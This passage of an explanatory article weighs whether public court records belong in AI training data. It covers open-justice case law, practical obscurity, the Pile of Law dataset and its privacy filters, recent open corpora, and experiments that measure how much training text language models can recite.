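# Should public court records be excluded from the training data of general AI models?

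## Court records, open justice and how models are trained

Court records are the documents that a court makes or receives: judgments, dockets, filings, hearing lists, registers and transcripts. In many countries anyone may read most of them, and since the 1990s courts, charities and companies have put a great many online. AI developers copy that text, along with much of the rest of the web, to train general models, which are meant for many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

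Court records are deliberately public, and they contain some of the most careful legal reasoning available for free. They also name people whom juries acquitted and preserve what witnesses said under compulsion about their health, money and marriages. Few of these people chose to be in court. The leading decisions on public access to courts help only indirectly in deciding whether developers should train models on these records, because they concern hearings, copying and publication, not training.

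### Open justice

Open justice is the principle that courts sit, give reasons and keep records in public unless there is a specific reason not to. Its best-known English statement is the House of Lords' decision in *Scott & Anor v Scott* (1913). In 1911 a judge had heard in private a wife's undefended petition to annul her marriage because of her husband's impotence. She later sent the transcript to his father, his sister and one other person to correct what she took to be a false account of the case, and a judge found her and her solicitor in contempt. The House of Lords overturned that finding. Viscount Haldane, the Lord Chancellor, held that anyone who wants a hearing held in private must show that justice cannot be done otherwise, a test that turns "not on convenience, but on necessity". Neither unsavoury evidence nor the agreement of both parties is enough to meet it.

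Haldane allowed exceptions for wards of court, for people whom the law then called lunatics, and for disputes over secret processes, where publicity would destroy what was at stake. He reasoned that publicity is a means to justice and must give way where it would defeat justice. Lord Atkinson acknowledged that a public hearing may be "painful, humiliating, or deterrent both to parties and witnesses", but wrote that the law tolerates this because public trial is the best security for impartial judging and for public confidence. The judgment still exposes the couple's private details, since more than a century later a free legal website carries it with their names, their wedding date and the ground of the petition.

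In the lecture *A Priceless Inheritance*, the former High Court judge Nicholas Mostyn draws two rules from *Scott*: the public may attend court, and the public may normally publish what was said there, including the judgment. A developer who copies judgments relies far more on the second rule than on the first. Lady Hale later said in the UK Supreme Court case *Cape v Dring* that the open justice principle applies to every court and tribunal exercising the state's judicial power, according to the News Media Association's *Supreme Court Calls For Courts Rules Bodies To Consider Importance*.

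American law has a separate right to the documents themselves. During the Watergate trial of President Nixon's former advisers, the court played some 22 hours of White House tapes, and broadcasters asked to copy and sell them. In *Nixon v. Warner Communications, Inc* (1978), the US Supreme Court recognised "a general right to inspect and copy public records and documents", including court records. People can generally use this right without proving any stake in the case. But the Court noted that courts had refused access to divorce files that would feed spite or scandal, to files that would supply newspapers with libels, and to business information that would hurt a litigant's competitive position. The case is the standard authority for a right to copy court records, but the broadcasters lost, largely because Congress had already created another route to the tapes.

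Two years later, the Supreme Court decided *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980), available on FindLaw, a legal information site. A judge had closed a man's fourth murder trial at the defence's request, after a reversed conviction and two mistrials, and found him not guilty the next day. The Court held that the public has a constitutional right to attend criminal trials, which a judge may override only for a weighty interest set out in findings. Chief Justice Burger wrote for a plurality, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes, though a majority accepted the right. He argued that openness discourages perjury and hidden bias, and that people find it hard "to accept what they are prohibited from observing". For other proceedings and records, American courts ask whether they have historically been open and whether public access helps them work, according to the Reporters Committee for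 Freedom of the Press.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a public hearing, though a court may exclude the press and public to protect, among other things, juveniles, private life or national security. Under the same article, judgments "shall be pronounced publicly", with no stated exception. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this requirement loosely. Its *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025) explains that a state can comply by leaving the judgment in the court's registry and publishing official collections, though it may never keep an entire decision secret. In disputes over where a child will live, according to the Irish site legalblog.ie, it is enough that people who can show an interest may obtain the full text. Article 6 therefore guarantees that judgments can be read, but it does not oblige any court to publish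 them in a form that suits bulk copying.

These rules serve several purposes. Nora Freeman Engstrom and others, in an abstract on LexBlog, say that public records reveal threats to health and safety, let citizens monitor people in power, and help people understand the law they must obey. That last purpose matters a great deal in common-law countries, where past judgments are part of the law, and a person who cannot read them is at a disadvantage against an opponent who can.

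The usual exceptions protect children, victims and sealed matters. In *Mraović v. Croatia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the closing of an entire rape trial to protect the victim, even though she had given interviews, and noted that the trial court had pronounced its judgment publicly. American courts may seal a document, removing it from public view, but Engstrom and others describe a strict test that requires a compelling interest and specific findings for each document. Practice on names varies more. The Centre for Law and Democracy (2017), a human rights organisation, found that some civil-law countries had tried to remove the names of prosecutors and sometimes even of judges, which protects the people whom open justice is meant to expose.

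### What each kind of record gives away

The phrase "court records" covers documents with very different contents.

| Record | What it is | Personal detail it usually carries |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | The decision and the reasons for it | Names, unless the court withholds them, and whatever facts the judge needed, which in family or asylum cases can be intimate |
| Docket | A running index of the steps in a case | Names, type of claim or charge, dates, outcome |
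| Filing | A paper that a party gives the court, with its exhibits | Often the most: addresses, finances, medical reports, untested allegations |
| Hearing list | The schedule of coming hearings | Names and often the charge, before any finding |
| Register | The court's lasting summary of results | Name, offence or debt, date, result, sometimes address or date of birth |
| Transcript | The spoken words of a hearing | Testimony, including that of victims and bystanders |

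The legal value runs in nearly the opposite order. A model can learn law from a judgment but almost none from a hearing list, which still links a name to an accusation. Courts already treat the categories differently. In the United States, federal filings are generally as fully available online as at the courthouse, once identifiers such as social security numbers are redacted (masked). But according to US Courts, the federal judiciary's website, some categories are not available remotely because they contain so much personal information. State courts have often gone further. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2017) reported that most state policies close a broad range of cases and documents, usually on the ground that reliable redaction is too difficult and expensive.

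### Practical obscurity

For most of their history, court records were legally public but hard to get. A person had to know which courthouse to visit, go there, and ask a clerk for the file. The effort this took gave the records some privacy, which nobody had planned and which lawyers call practical obscurity.

The phrase entered the law through the US Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS reporter and a press organisation had asked the FBI for the "rap sheet", or criminal-history summary, of a man whose family company a state commission had linked to organised crime. The FBI held such sheets on more than 24 million people. The requesters argued that arrests and convictions are public events, so there was almost no privacy left to protect. The Court disagreed because it saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses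 and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It also noted that 47 states restricted public access to such summaries, although the events in them were public.

The decision has limits that its admirers sometimes overlook. It concerned a request for a police file under the Freedom of Information Act, which exists to expose the conduct of agencies. It gave nobody a right to keep a court file obscure. The Court also noted that privacy under the Act differs from privacy under the Constitution, citing an earlier case in which it had barred a state from punishing the publication of a rape victim's name taken from public records. The idea that carries over to model training is that gathering public facts together can do harm that the scattered facts did not.

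Helen Nissenbaum, an American philosopher of technology, developed a similar intuition into a general theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argues that each setting has its own norms for how information is shared, and that breaking those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. Whether sharing breaks the norms depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. Suppose a subpoena forces a witness to describe a miscarriage in court. The norms of a trial allow people in the public gallery to hear it. If her landlord learns the same fact by typing her name into a chatbot, the recipient and the conditions have changed.

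Hood and Nissenbaum (2013), in *Information Flows in Online Court Records*, applied the theory to American court records and observed that most of them had remained in practical obscurity before they became electronic. The Canadian scholars Jane Bailey and Jacquelyn Burkell argue in the *Ottawa Law Review* that online access to the personal details of parties and witnesses endangers privacy while adding little to transparency or access to justice. They would make those details harder to obtain, as they were before records went online.

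Nissenbaum's theory is very influential, and even a critical article, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, concedes that it may be the dominant account among scholars of privacy policy in law and computer science. How it applies to court records is still open to argument, because the norm of the courtroom is itself publicity. If that norm is that anyone may know what happens in court, then no recipient is improper, including a chatbot's user. If it is that anyone who makes the effort may know, then a chatbot breaks the norm by removing the effort. *Scott* does not settle which norm applies, since in 1913 the two had the same effect in practice.

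### How training works, and what stays in the weights

A general AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions or more of adjustable numbers that start out random.

Training data is the text that sets them. A developer collects it, filters it, removes many of the duplicates and runs it through the function passage by passage. Suppose a passage reads "The court dismissed the appeal". The function receives the first four words, and the program checks what probability *p* it gave to "appeal". The error, called the loss, is −log *p*. At a probability of 0.25 the loss is about 1.39; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Calculus shows, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and the program moves each weight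 a tiny step that way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

The program repeats this across trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it behaves as an assistant.

Training produces a set of weights, and no judgment has its own separate place among them. Each passage changes a huge number of weights very slightly, and later passages change them again. The model mostly retains what many passages share, such as the layout of a judgment or the elements of negligence. But sometimes it stores specific text closely enough to reproduce it, which is called memorization. Getting the model to output that text is called extraction. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so a widely copied judgment is at greater risk than a filing that appeared once. Measured rates differ widely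 between models and documents.

If a court seals a record or quashes a conviction after a model has memorized the record, the developer cannot find it in the weights and delete it. The thorough remedy is to retrain the model without the record, which is very expensive. Cheaper methods try to suppress the text in the weights or block it from the output, but they are less reliable.

Retrieval, unlike training, does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, the software looks up a document in an outside source and gives the text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. If the court has taken the document down, later searches of that source will not find it, although searches of other sources may find copies. In one respect, retrieval is closer than training to the clearinghouse that worried the Supreme Court in 1989, because it can gather scattered records about a named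 person on request. Excluding court records from training data would not prevent this.

LLMpedia, an online encyclopedia written by language models, gives a small illustration of what a model can recall from its weights alone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the entry on *Richmond Newspapers, Inc. v. Virginia* without retrieval. The entry gets the holding right but dates the argument to October 8, 1980 and the decision to February 25, 1980, seven months before the argument. The case was actually argued on February 19 and decided on July 2. One entry from one small model is little evidence of how often such errors occur, but a similar error about a person's criminal history would matter much more.

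### The case against inclusion, and the reply

Critics who want court records excluded worry first that models will memorize personal details. Filings contain addresses, diagnoses and account numbers that redaction missed, and a sealing order cannot remove them from a trained model. The Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection*, a page of guidance on AI in the justice system, endorses the view that the best protection is to reduce or remove the need to collect personal data for training. How serious this risk is depends on how often people can extract such details from a model and whether the details were already easy to find by searching.

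Training on court records can do a different harm to people whom the courts cleared or meant to protect. A footnote in *Nixon v. Warner* names a defendant whom the jury acquitted and another whose conviction was reversed on appeal. *Richmond Newspapers* names a man who was tried four times for murder and finally found not guilty. A reader of either opinion sees the outcome beside the name. Training doesn't ensure that a model will connect the two, because a name and a crime may appear together many times across dockets, lists and news reports while the acquittal appears once. For juveniles, the danger lies more in mistakes and timing, since a court may seal a file only after someone has copied it. Article 10 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is also a legal obstacle, because it restricts the processing of personal data about criminal convictions and offences.

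Critics also point to bias in sentencing. If judges in some period gave one group heavier sentences for the same conduct, the records contain that pattern, and a model trained to predict the next word will tend to reproduce it. Redacting names would not prevent this harm, because it does not depend on identifying anyone.

Defenders of inclusion appeal to open justice, arguing that the law made these documents public so that anyone could read, quote and use them without explaining why. Many people who cannot afford a lawyer now ask a general model their legal questions, and a model trained without judgments would have to learn the law from news stories, blogs and forums. Those sources name the same defendants but often report the outcome less carefully, so exclusion could remove the most accurate account of a prosecution and leave less accurate ones. Exclusion would also favour people who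 can pay for a specialist legal product.

The critics' best response is that the defenders' argument does not require names. People can scrutinise judges, and models can learn the law, from text that does not identify witnesses, and a retrieval system can fetch the full judgment for a user who has a reason to see it. Defenders reply that retrieval helps only if the model can already understand judgments, which it learns to do by training on them, and that masking names across millions of documents is expensive and often fails. Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts: how much personal detail models reproduce, how well redaction works, and how much legal ability a model loses without the records.

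## Pile of Law: a training set built from court text

Courts have spent a long time deciding which personal details to keep out of public documents, and developers could learn from their decisions. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), all at Stanford University, built the *Pile of Law* training set around that idea. It contains about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources, or roughly 30 billion words in 10 million documents, and anyone can download it.

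More than half of the Pile of Law is court text, nearly all of it American. It contains about 79 gigabytes of judicial opinions (some 4.5 million) and about 70 gigabytes of docket entries and filings, all from CourtListener, a free legal database run by a non-profit. The filings, which include briefs and exhibits, go back only to 2018 because CourtListener limits how fast anyone can download them. The rest of the collection includes about 56 gigabytes of contracts, 18 gigabytes of decisions on veterans' benefits, statutes, congressional hearings, and posts from two Reddit forums about legal advice. Canadian appeal courts and the European Court of Human Rights together supply less than half a gigabyte.

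### Courts as the first filter

Henderson and colleagues compared five prominent papers on training data, including those on OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, and found no explicit filter for private information in any of them. Courts and agencies, however, had long been weighing openness against privacy, in rules that judges, legislators and the public had argued over. Because every document in a court's archive has already come under that court's rules, Henderson and colleagues argue that each subset of their data arrives filtered according to the norms of its own jurisdiction, and that "there is no need to reinvent law".

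The Pile of Law paper compares legal systems and finds that almost all protect the identity of minors, and none normally lets courts publish dates of birth, financial account numbers or identity numbers. The systems differ on naming parties and keeping criminal records public. American, Canadian and Chinese courts name the parties in ordinary civil cases, while German courts remove all identifying information from published judgments. American federal courts almost never take a criminal case off the public record, whereas Germany expunges most criminal records a few years after the sentence ends.

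The argument works well against developers who filter nothing, but it has two weak points. A redaction rule does not guarantee that anyone followed it. In American federal courts, Federal Rule 5.2 makes the people who file documents responsible for redacting them, and "Pile of Law" accepts that sensitive material may have slipped through. CourtListener already screens for social security numbers, and "Pile of Law" reports a second check with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal identifiers.

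The other weakness is harder to fix with software. Courts wrote these rules to govern publication, with readers of individual documents in mind. Pile of Law infers consent because parties to federal lawsuits have "ample notice" that their names will become public. That is fair for publication, but a person who sued an employer in 2009 had no notice that a chatbot might learn from the complaint, and a witness under subpoena did not choose to take part. On Nissenbaum's contextual view of privacy, the court's decision to publish does not settle whether training is acceptable.

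### From court rules to a developer's rules

Henderson and colleagues use the comparison to advise anyone preparing training data, from courts or elsewhere, to start by removing what nearly every legal system removes: the names of juveniles, dates of birth, and account and identity numbers. They apply this advice even to text on public web pages. The American federal rule against filing a date of birth applies whether or not the date is already public elsewhere, which they take as a sign that availability alone does not make a detail harmless.

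Pile of Law then proposes American court rules as a minimum standard for filtering. The American system is the most open of those the paper compares, so a developer who filters less than an American court requires falls below the most permissive of these standards. In 2022, this minimum would still have been stricter than much of the field's practice.

Beyond that minimum, whether to withhold information depends on context. American judges may let someone who alleges a sexual assault sue under a pseudonym, and the Justice Department keeps immigration applications from public view. A developer could try to learn such distinctions from legal text or, as a stopgap, remove people's information when they ask. Pile of Law uses the second approach. A person first asks the original publisher, such as CourtListener, to take the document down or change it, and then tells the dataset's maintainers,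 who update their copy. If the publisher refuses and the material is especially harmful, the maintainers will consider the case individually. This process takes little work and keeps the dataset in step with its sources. But it helps only people who know they are in the dataset, and it does nothing about models already trained on an earlier copy.

German practice is stricter than American practice and removes every party's name. "Pile of Law" treats the choice between the two approaches as one of values, and suggests that developers start from the jurisdiction whose balance they share. The dataset does not follow the German rule because common-law judges refer to precedents by the parties' names, so a crude filter would turn "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote" into a sentence with no case and no judge. This objection is weaker against software that can tell *Brown* the precedent from Brown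 the witness, a distinction language models can draw much more easily now than in 2022.

### Learning when to hide a name

Henderson and colleagues tested whether a model can learn when a court withholds a name. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, publishes some decisions under the applicant's full name and others under initials, such as "Matter of A-B-C-". The researchers split the dataset's published immigration decisions, about 2,200 in total, into paragraphs and masked every reference to the applicant, including words such as "respondent". They labelled each paragraph by whether its case heading used initials, then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the label from the masked text.

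The model reached an F1 score of about 80% on paragraphs held back from training. F1 combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of paragraphs marked "pseudonym" that came from pseudonymous cases. Recall is the share of paragraphs from pseudonymous cases that the model marked "pseudonym". If both were 80%, 200 of every 1,000 paragraphs that should hide a name would still show it.

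To test what the model had learned, Pile of Law used short biographies from an unrelated collection, with names and pronouns removed and one sentence added at the start of each. The model became more likely to recommend a pseudonym when the added sentence was about seeking asylum or surviving torture, and less likely when it was about a criminal offence. This matches federal regulations, which restrict the disclosure of asylum information but allow it in connection with criminal proceedings. A separate analysis of vocabulary, which controlled for the year of each decision, linked pseudonyms to words about asylum, immigration status and mental competency, but also to many ordinary legal terms that probably had nothing to do with the Board's reasons.

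So the model learned something real, but its F1 score doesn't show how far it beat a trivial rule unless we know what share of the paragraphs came from pseudonymous cases. If that share is *q*, a program that always answered "pseudonym" would have perfect recall, a precision of *q*, and an F1 of 2*q* ÷ (1 + *q*), which reaches 80% when *q* is two-thirds. The labels are also coarse, because a paragraph about filing deadlines counts as "pseudonym" if the case used one. They reflect one agency's habits, which changed over the years. The paper describes its experiments as demonstrative and says the filters would probably need more work on very different text. Even a perfect filter would only flag passages. Someone would still have to remove the name everywhere it appears, and the facts that could identify the person would remain.

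Two smaller tests point the same way. The researchers took about 500 paragraphs in which American courts had written "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe" and made 100 versions of each with an ordinary name instead. A model trained on Pile of Law preferred "Jane Doe" by about three points more than a standard model did, and the difference remained after they adjusted for its general tendency to use the phrase. They also ran a medical-privacy tool over decisions from two agencies that judge disability claims. It flagged practically every decision, mostly for dates and hospital names. But doctors' names appeared in about 26% of the Labor Department's decisions and only 0.36% of the veterans' board's. The researchers suggest this is because fraud by doctors is more common in workers' compensation, so the public has more interest in knowing who they are. A filter that applied one rule to all medical text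 would erase that difference.

### Court text in current training sets

Pile of Law's licence forbids commercial use of the compilation, but the American court documents in it are free of copyright. The lack of copyright has made court records attractive to developers worried about copyright lawsuits, and several large open collections released in 2025 include them.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text in *The Common Pile v0.1* and trained two models on a filtered version. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) drew more on court files in *The KL3M Data Project*, taking dockets and documents from RECAP, an archive of American federal court papers. *Common Corpus* (2025) covers many languages and draws on the same American case law. On a smaller scale, *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) describes bulk access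 to Canadian decisions, which developers could add to a training set.

| Collection | Court text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile (Kandpal and colleagues) | 6.7 million American cases | 19.4 billion |
| KL3M (Bommarito and colleagues) | 6.9 million American cases | 16.7 billion |
| | Dockets | 7.4 billion |
| | RECAP material | 71.3 billion |
| *Common Corpus* | 6.8 million American cases, 1658 to 2020 | 13.8 billion |
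| | CourtListener data, including opinions and federal filings | 22.6 billion |
| *Canadian Legal Data* | 34,256 Federal Court decisions | 0.41 billion |
| | 7,918 Tax Court decisions | 0.11 billion |

The three large case-law collections overlap heavily, and their token counts differ mainly because the projects count tokens differently. They differ more in what else they contain. KL3M has nearly five times as much docket and RECAP material as case law, so most of its court text is the kind least useful for learning law and most revealing about individuals. Court text of all kinds makes up about 7% of KL3M's estimated 1,348 billion tokens.

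Kandpal and colleagues used software to replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in their case law with placeholders. They describe no step for names, birth dates or identity numbers, the details that Henderson and colleagues put first, so the Common Pile relies on whatever the courts removed. Bommarito and colleagues check whether each source was free of copyright from the start, whether it has since entered the public domain, and whether a licence permits training. They list data privacy among the legal issues that language models raise, but treat copyright and contract as the most material and manageable risks. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes making CourtListener text more readable by correcting scanning errors and deleting boilerplate.

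Ordinary cleaning can also damage legal text. Henderson and colleagues tested four toxicity filters on quotations from the US Supreme Court. All four rated a passage from *Loving v. Virginia*, which quotes a ban on interracial marriage that the Court was about to strike down, as more toxic than a notoriously racist line from *Dred Scott*. Henderson and colleagues warned that filtering whole documents could delete landmark civil rights decisions and leave *Dred Scott* in. Kandpal and colleagues also screened the Common Pile's case law for toxic language, though not with any of these four filters. Length, toxicity and other filters together removed under 3% of the cases, so any such loss is small, though it may not be random.

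Anyone can inspect these open collections, but outsiders depend on developers' own accounts of the data behind commercial models. Castro (2026), in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, notes that a California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training datasets, including whether these contain personal information. Such a summary need not name a court or a legal database, so a reader could learn that a model's data included personal information without learning whether any of it came from dockets.

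### What a model gains from court text

The argument for including court records is weak if models perform just as well without them. The closest thing to a test comes from Henderson and colleagues, who trained a model on a 30-gigabyte sample of Pile of Law and compared it with BERT-large, a general model of similar size that Google had trained on books and Wikipedia. They used CaseHOLD, a benchmark in which a model picks the statement of law for which a court cited an earlier case. The Pile of Law model scored 75.0, and BERT-large scored 71.3. A smaller model trained only on case law scored 78.5 after tuning.

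Training on court text therefore helps a model answer questions about court text, and helps more than training on a broader mix of legal text. But the 3.7-point gap is not a reliable estimate of what a general model would lose if court records were excluded. The two models differed in vocabulary and training method as well as in data, and the legal sample included contracts and statutes. Pile of Law reports that training was unstable and may have stopped too early. CaseHOLD also draws its questions from judicial opinions, which favours a model trained on many of them. Both models are also tiny by 2026 standards. A general model trained on trillions of words of other text may have less to gain from judgments, or may be better at using what they contain.

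Kandpal and colleagues offer indirect evidence about how case law affects general ability. Case law makes up 1.94% of the mixture on which they trained their models. They trained on it once, but on Wikipedia and scientific papers six times, and left it out of the final phase, which they reserved for their highest-quality sources. They set these proportions partly by training small models on individual sources and scoring them on tests of common sense and general knowledge, none of which measured legal skill. When they compared whole collections in the same way, KL3M came last, averaging 36.2 against 43.7 for the best web-based set. That result is weak evidence about court records, since securities filings make up more than 70% of KL3M.

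The same team showed how to measure the effect of excluding a source. They retrained a small model without a set of question-and-answer tasks that made up about half a percent of the mixture, and the average score fell from 40.8 to 40.0. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment for court text. A useful one would train otherwise identical models on all the court records, on the same records with the names masked, and on none, then test them with and without retrieval on the legal questions that people without lawyers ask. The masked version matters most because it would show whether models need the names. Until someone runs this experiment, it is plausible but unmeasured that exclusion would badly weaken models' legal ability, and the same is true of the opposite claim.

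### The case for keeping public data open

The 2026 article quoted above, which Daniel Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes the broadest argument for leaving public text available. He argues that models trained only on licensed material would be brittle because they would miss informal language and niche subjects, and that public records also give developers facts for checking a model's answers. He warns that countries that restrict training on public data will lose AI development to those that do not. He would regulate harmful outputs and leave training inputs mostly alone because, he says, models "do not store documents or databases in a retrievable form" and removing one item's influence after training is extremely difficult.

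Castro writes about public data as a whole, and his argument is weaker when applied to court records alone. He supports the point about competition with a count of 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from the European Union, but concedes that factors other than access to data may explain the gap. A rule that covered only court records would remove around 2% of a mixture like the Common Pile's, which is very unlikely to make the industry move to another continent. Checking answers against public records doesn't require training on them either, since a model can retrieve them instead. The point about brittleness applies better to court records, because a model trained without judgments would learn the law mostly second-hand.

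The technical premise is too strong because it leaves out memorization. Henderson and colleagues were already citing studies of memorization in 2022. The difficulty of removing information after training also weakens Castro's conclusion, because if a mistake is nearly impossible to undo, there is more reason to take care beforehand.

Castro's own proposal does address training inputs. It would give legal protection to developers who filter sensitive personal information before training, respect websites' opt-out signals and disclose in general terms what data they used. This is close to what Henderson and colleagues recommend, but it would not fully protect people named in court records. Castro suggests prohibiting systems from disclosing "non-public personal information", but a bankruptcy or an acquittal in a public file is public, so a chatbot could repeat it to a landlord without breaking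 the rule. The opt-out signal is also controlled by whoever runs the website, so a witness named in a judgment has no say in it, and a court that sends the signal cannot make it apply to other sites that hold copies.

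## Extraction experiments: how much of a document a model can repeat

Researchers can test the claim that models do not store documents in a retrievable form. They give a model the opening words of a passage from its training data (the prefix) and check whether it continues with the words that come next in the document. If models can recite court filings this way, people named in them have a strong reason to want those filings left out of training. If models almost never can, the privacy case for exclusion is much weaker, although the concerns about bias and Article 10 remain.

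### The probability of reciting a passage

Because a model gives every possible next token a probability, the chance that it produces one particular continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first true token after the prefix, *p*₂ is the probability of the second token once the first is in place, and so on to the last. Jamie Hayes and colleagues developed this measure in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). Researchers usually take a prefix of 50 tokens and a continuation of 50, about 37 words each. Running the true passage through the model once gives all 50 probabilities, so they don't have to generate any text.

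If someone enters the same prefix many times, the model will produce the true continuation in about a fraction *p* of the attempts, so the expected number of attempts is 1/*p*. Small differences per token add up quickly:

| Probability of each token | *p* for 50 tokens | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.6 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 194 |
| 0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ |

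The figure of 194 attempts is an average. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so someone who wanted a 95% chance of seeing the passage would need about 580 attempts. A model rarely assigns a probability of 0.9 to every token of ordinary prose, because most sentences could continue in several ways. If it assigns probabilities that high for 37 words in a row, it has almost certainly memorized the passage.

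Older experiments asked only for the model's single most likely continuation and checked whether it matched the original. This misses passages that the model would produce only after repeated attempts. Hayes and colleagues compared the two methods on the Enron emails, the internal messages of a bankrupt American energy company. Like court records, these are personal documents that became public through an official process. For Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, 3.07% of the emails tested were extractable under the older method, and as many as 16.07% were when repeated attempts were allowed.

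### Reciting whole books

Copyright lawsuits have prompted the most detailed work on individual documents. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time, calculated *p* for the 50 tokens that followed each prefix, and counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.001. To reach that threshold, a model must give the true tokens an average probability of about 87%.

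Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book. A model can therefore memorize a 300-page document, and the average rate across a collection is a poor guide to how much of any one document it can repeat. This matters for court records because the harm to a person named in a filing depends on what the model does with that filing, not on how it handles the others.

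Exact matching also misses near-copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted a continuation as a match if it was within five token changes of the true one. Of the Wikipedia passages they tested from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 0.61% were extractable under the older exact test and at least 2.57% under the new method. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space beside a dash. In a court record, though, a continuation that reversed the meaning by dropping the "not" from "not guilty" would still count as a near-copy.

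### Telling memorization from a good guess

Some text is so predictable that a capable model can produce it without having trained on it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 comparable passages from entries dated after the data ended. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was probably just good prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from one passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

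They applied the same comparison to four books in Llama 3.1's training data. For each, they used as the threshold the highest *p* reached by the own prose of a later book by the same author, published after the training data ended. By that standard, the 70-billion-weight Llama had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and essentially none of *Killer Instinct*.

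These thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a *p* of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. *First Principles* therefore proposes that "extractable memorization" should meet two conditions: *p* is higher than prediction alone can explain, and a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce the passage.

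The 68.5% figure might matter to a regulator deciding whether a model's weights contain personal data, but a witness worried about a landlord or an employer seeing the record should care about the 12.3%, because nobody will see the rest.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticizes a paper that reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books, because it ignored the possibility that a model can predict text it has not memorized. The paper's main measure counted any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt, and its prompts included a detailed summary of the excerpt. Short matches can happen by chance, and a summary supplies many of the names and phrases that the model then appears to recall. Cooper defends the usual minimum match length of 50 tokens. The problem is especially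 serious for legal writing, which is full of stock phrases. A model can complete "viewing the evidence in the light most favorable to" because it has learned how American judges write, so the completion is not evidence that it remembers any particular case.

Most extraction experiments use models that continue text. Chatbots, which developers have trained to answer questions, are much less likely to recite training data in the standard tests, though attackers can sometimes get around that training. Fine-tuning, or further training on new text, can also restore a model's recall of documents from its earlier training.

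### What makes a model memorize

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the first extraction study of a large language model in 2021. Two years later they identified the three main influences on how many sequences a model memorizes. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) summarises these as the size of the model, the length of the prompt and how often a text appears in the training data.

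Model size has a large effect on how much text can be extracted. Counting near-copies, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, 535 from the 13-billion version and 4,324 from the 70-billion version. On the Enron emails, doubling the size of a Pythia model roughly doubled the extraction rate. Model family also matters. Chen and colleagues compared 20 models from six families and found differences of up to a hundredfold between families, which they attribute largely to the training data.

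A longer prompt makes extraction easier because it leaves fewer plausible continuations. For the Pythia models, 16 or fewer tokens of a 32-token prompt were often enough to extract a memorized passage, though that is still much more text than a person's name.

Developers can control repetition more easily than the other influences on memorization. To test its effect, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and inserted chosen passages a set number of times, from zero to 256. They assigned the number of copies at random, so they could attribute differences in recall to repetition rather than to some passages being easier to memorize. More copies led to more memorization, and the larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one.

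They also found that the same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, so a passage's share of the data matters as well as the number of copies. The finished model did not retain passages inserted only in the first quarter of training, while passages inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than passages spread throughout. The timing tests used only the 1-billion-weight model, which is very small by current standards.

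### Measurements on court text

Almost all of this evidence comes from books, emails and Wikipedia. Direct measurements on court text are rare, but there are at least two.

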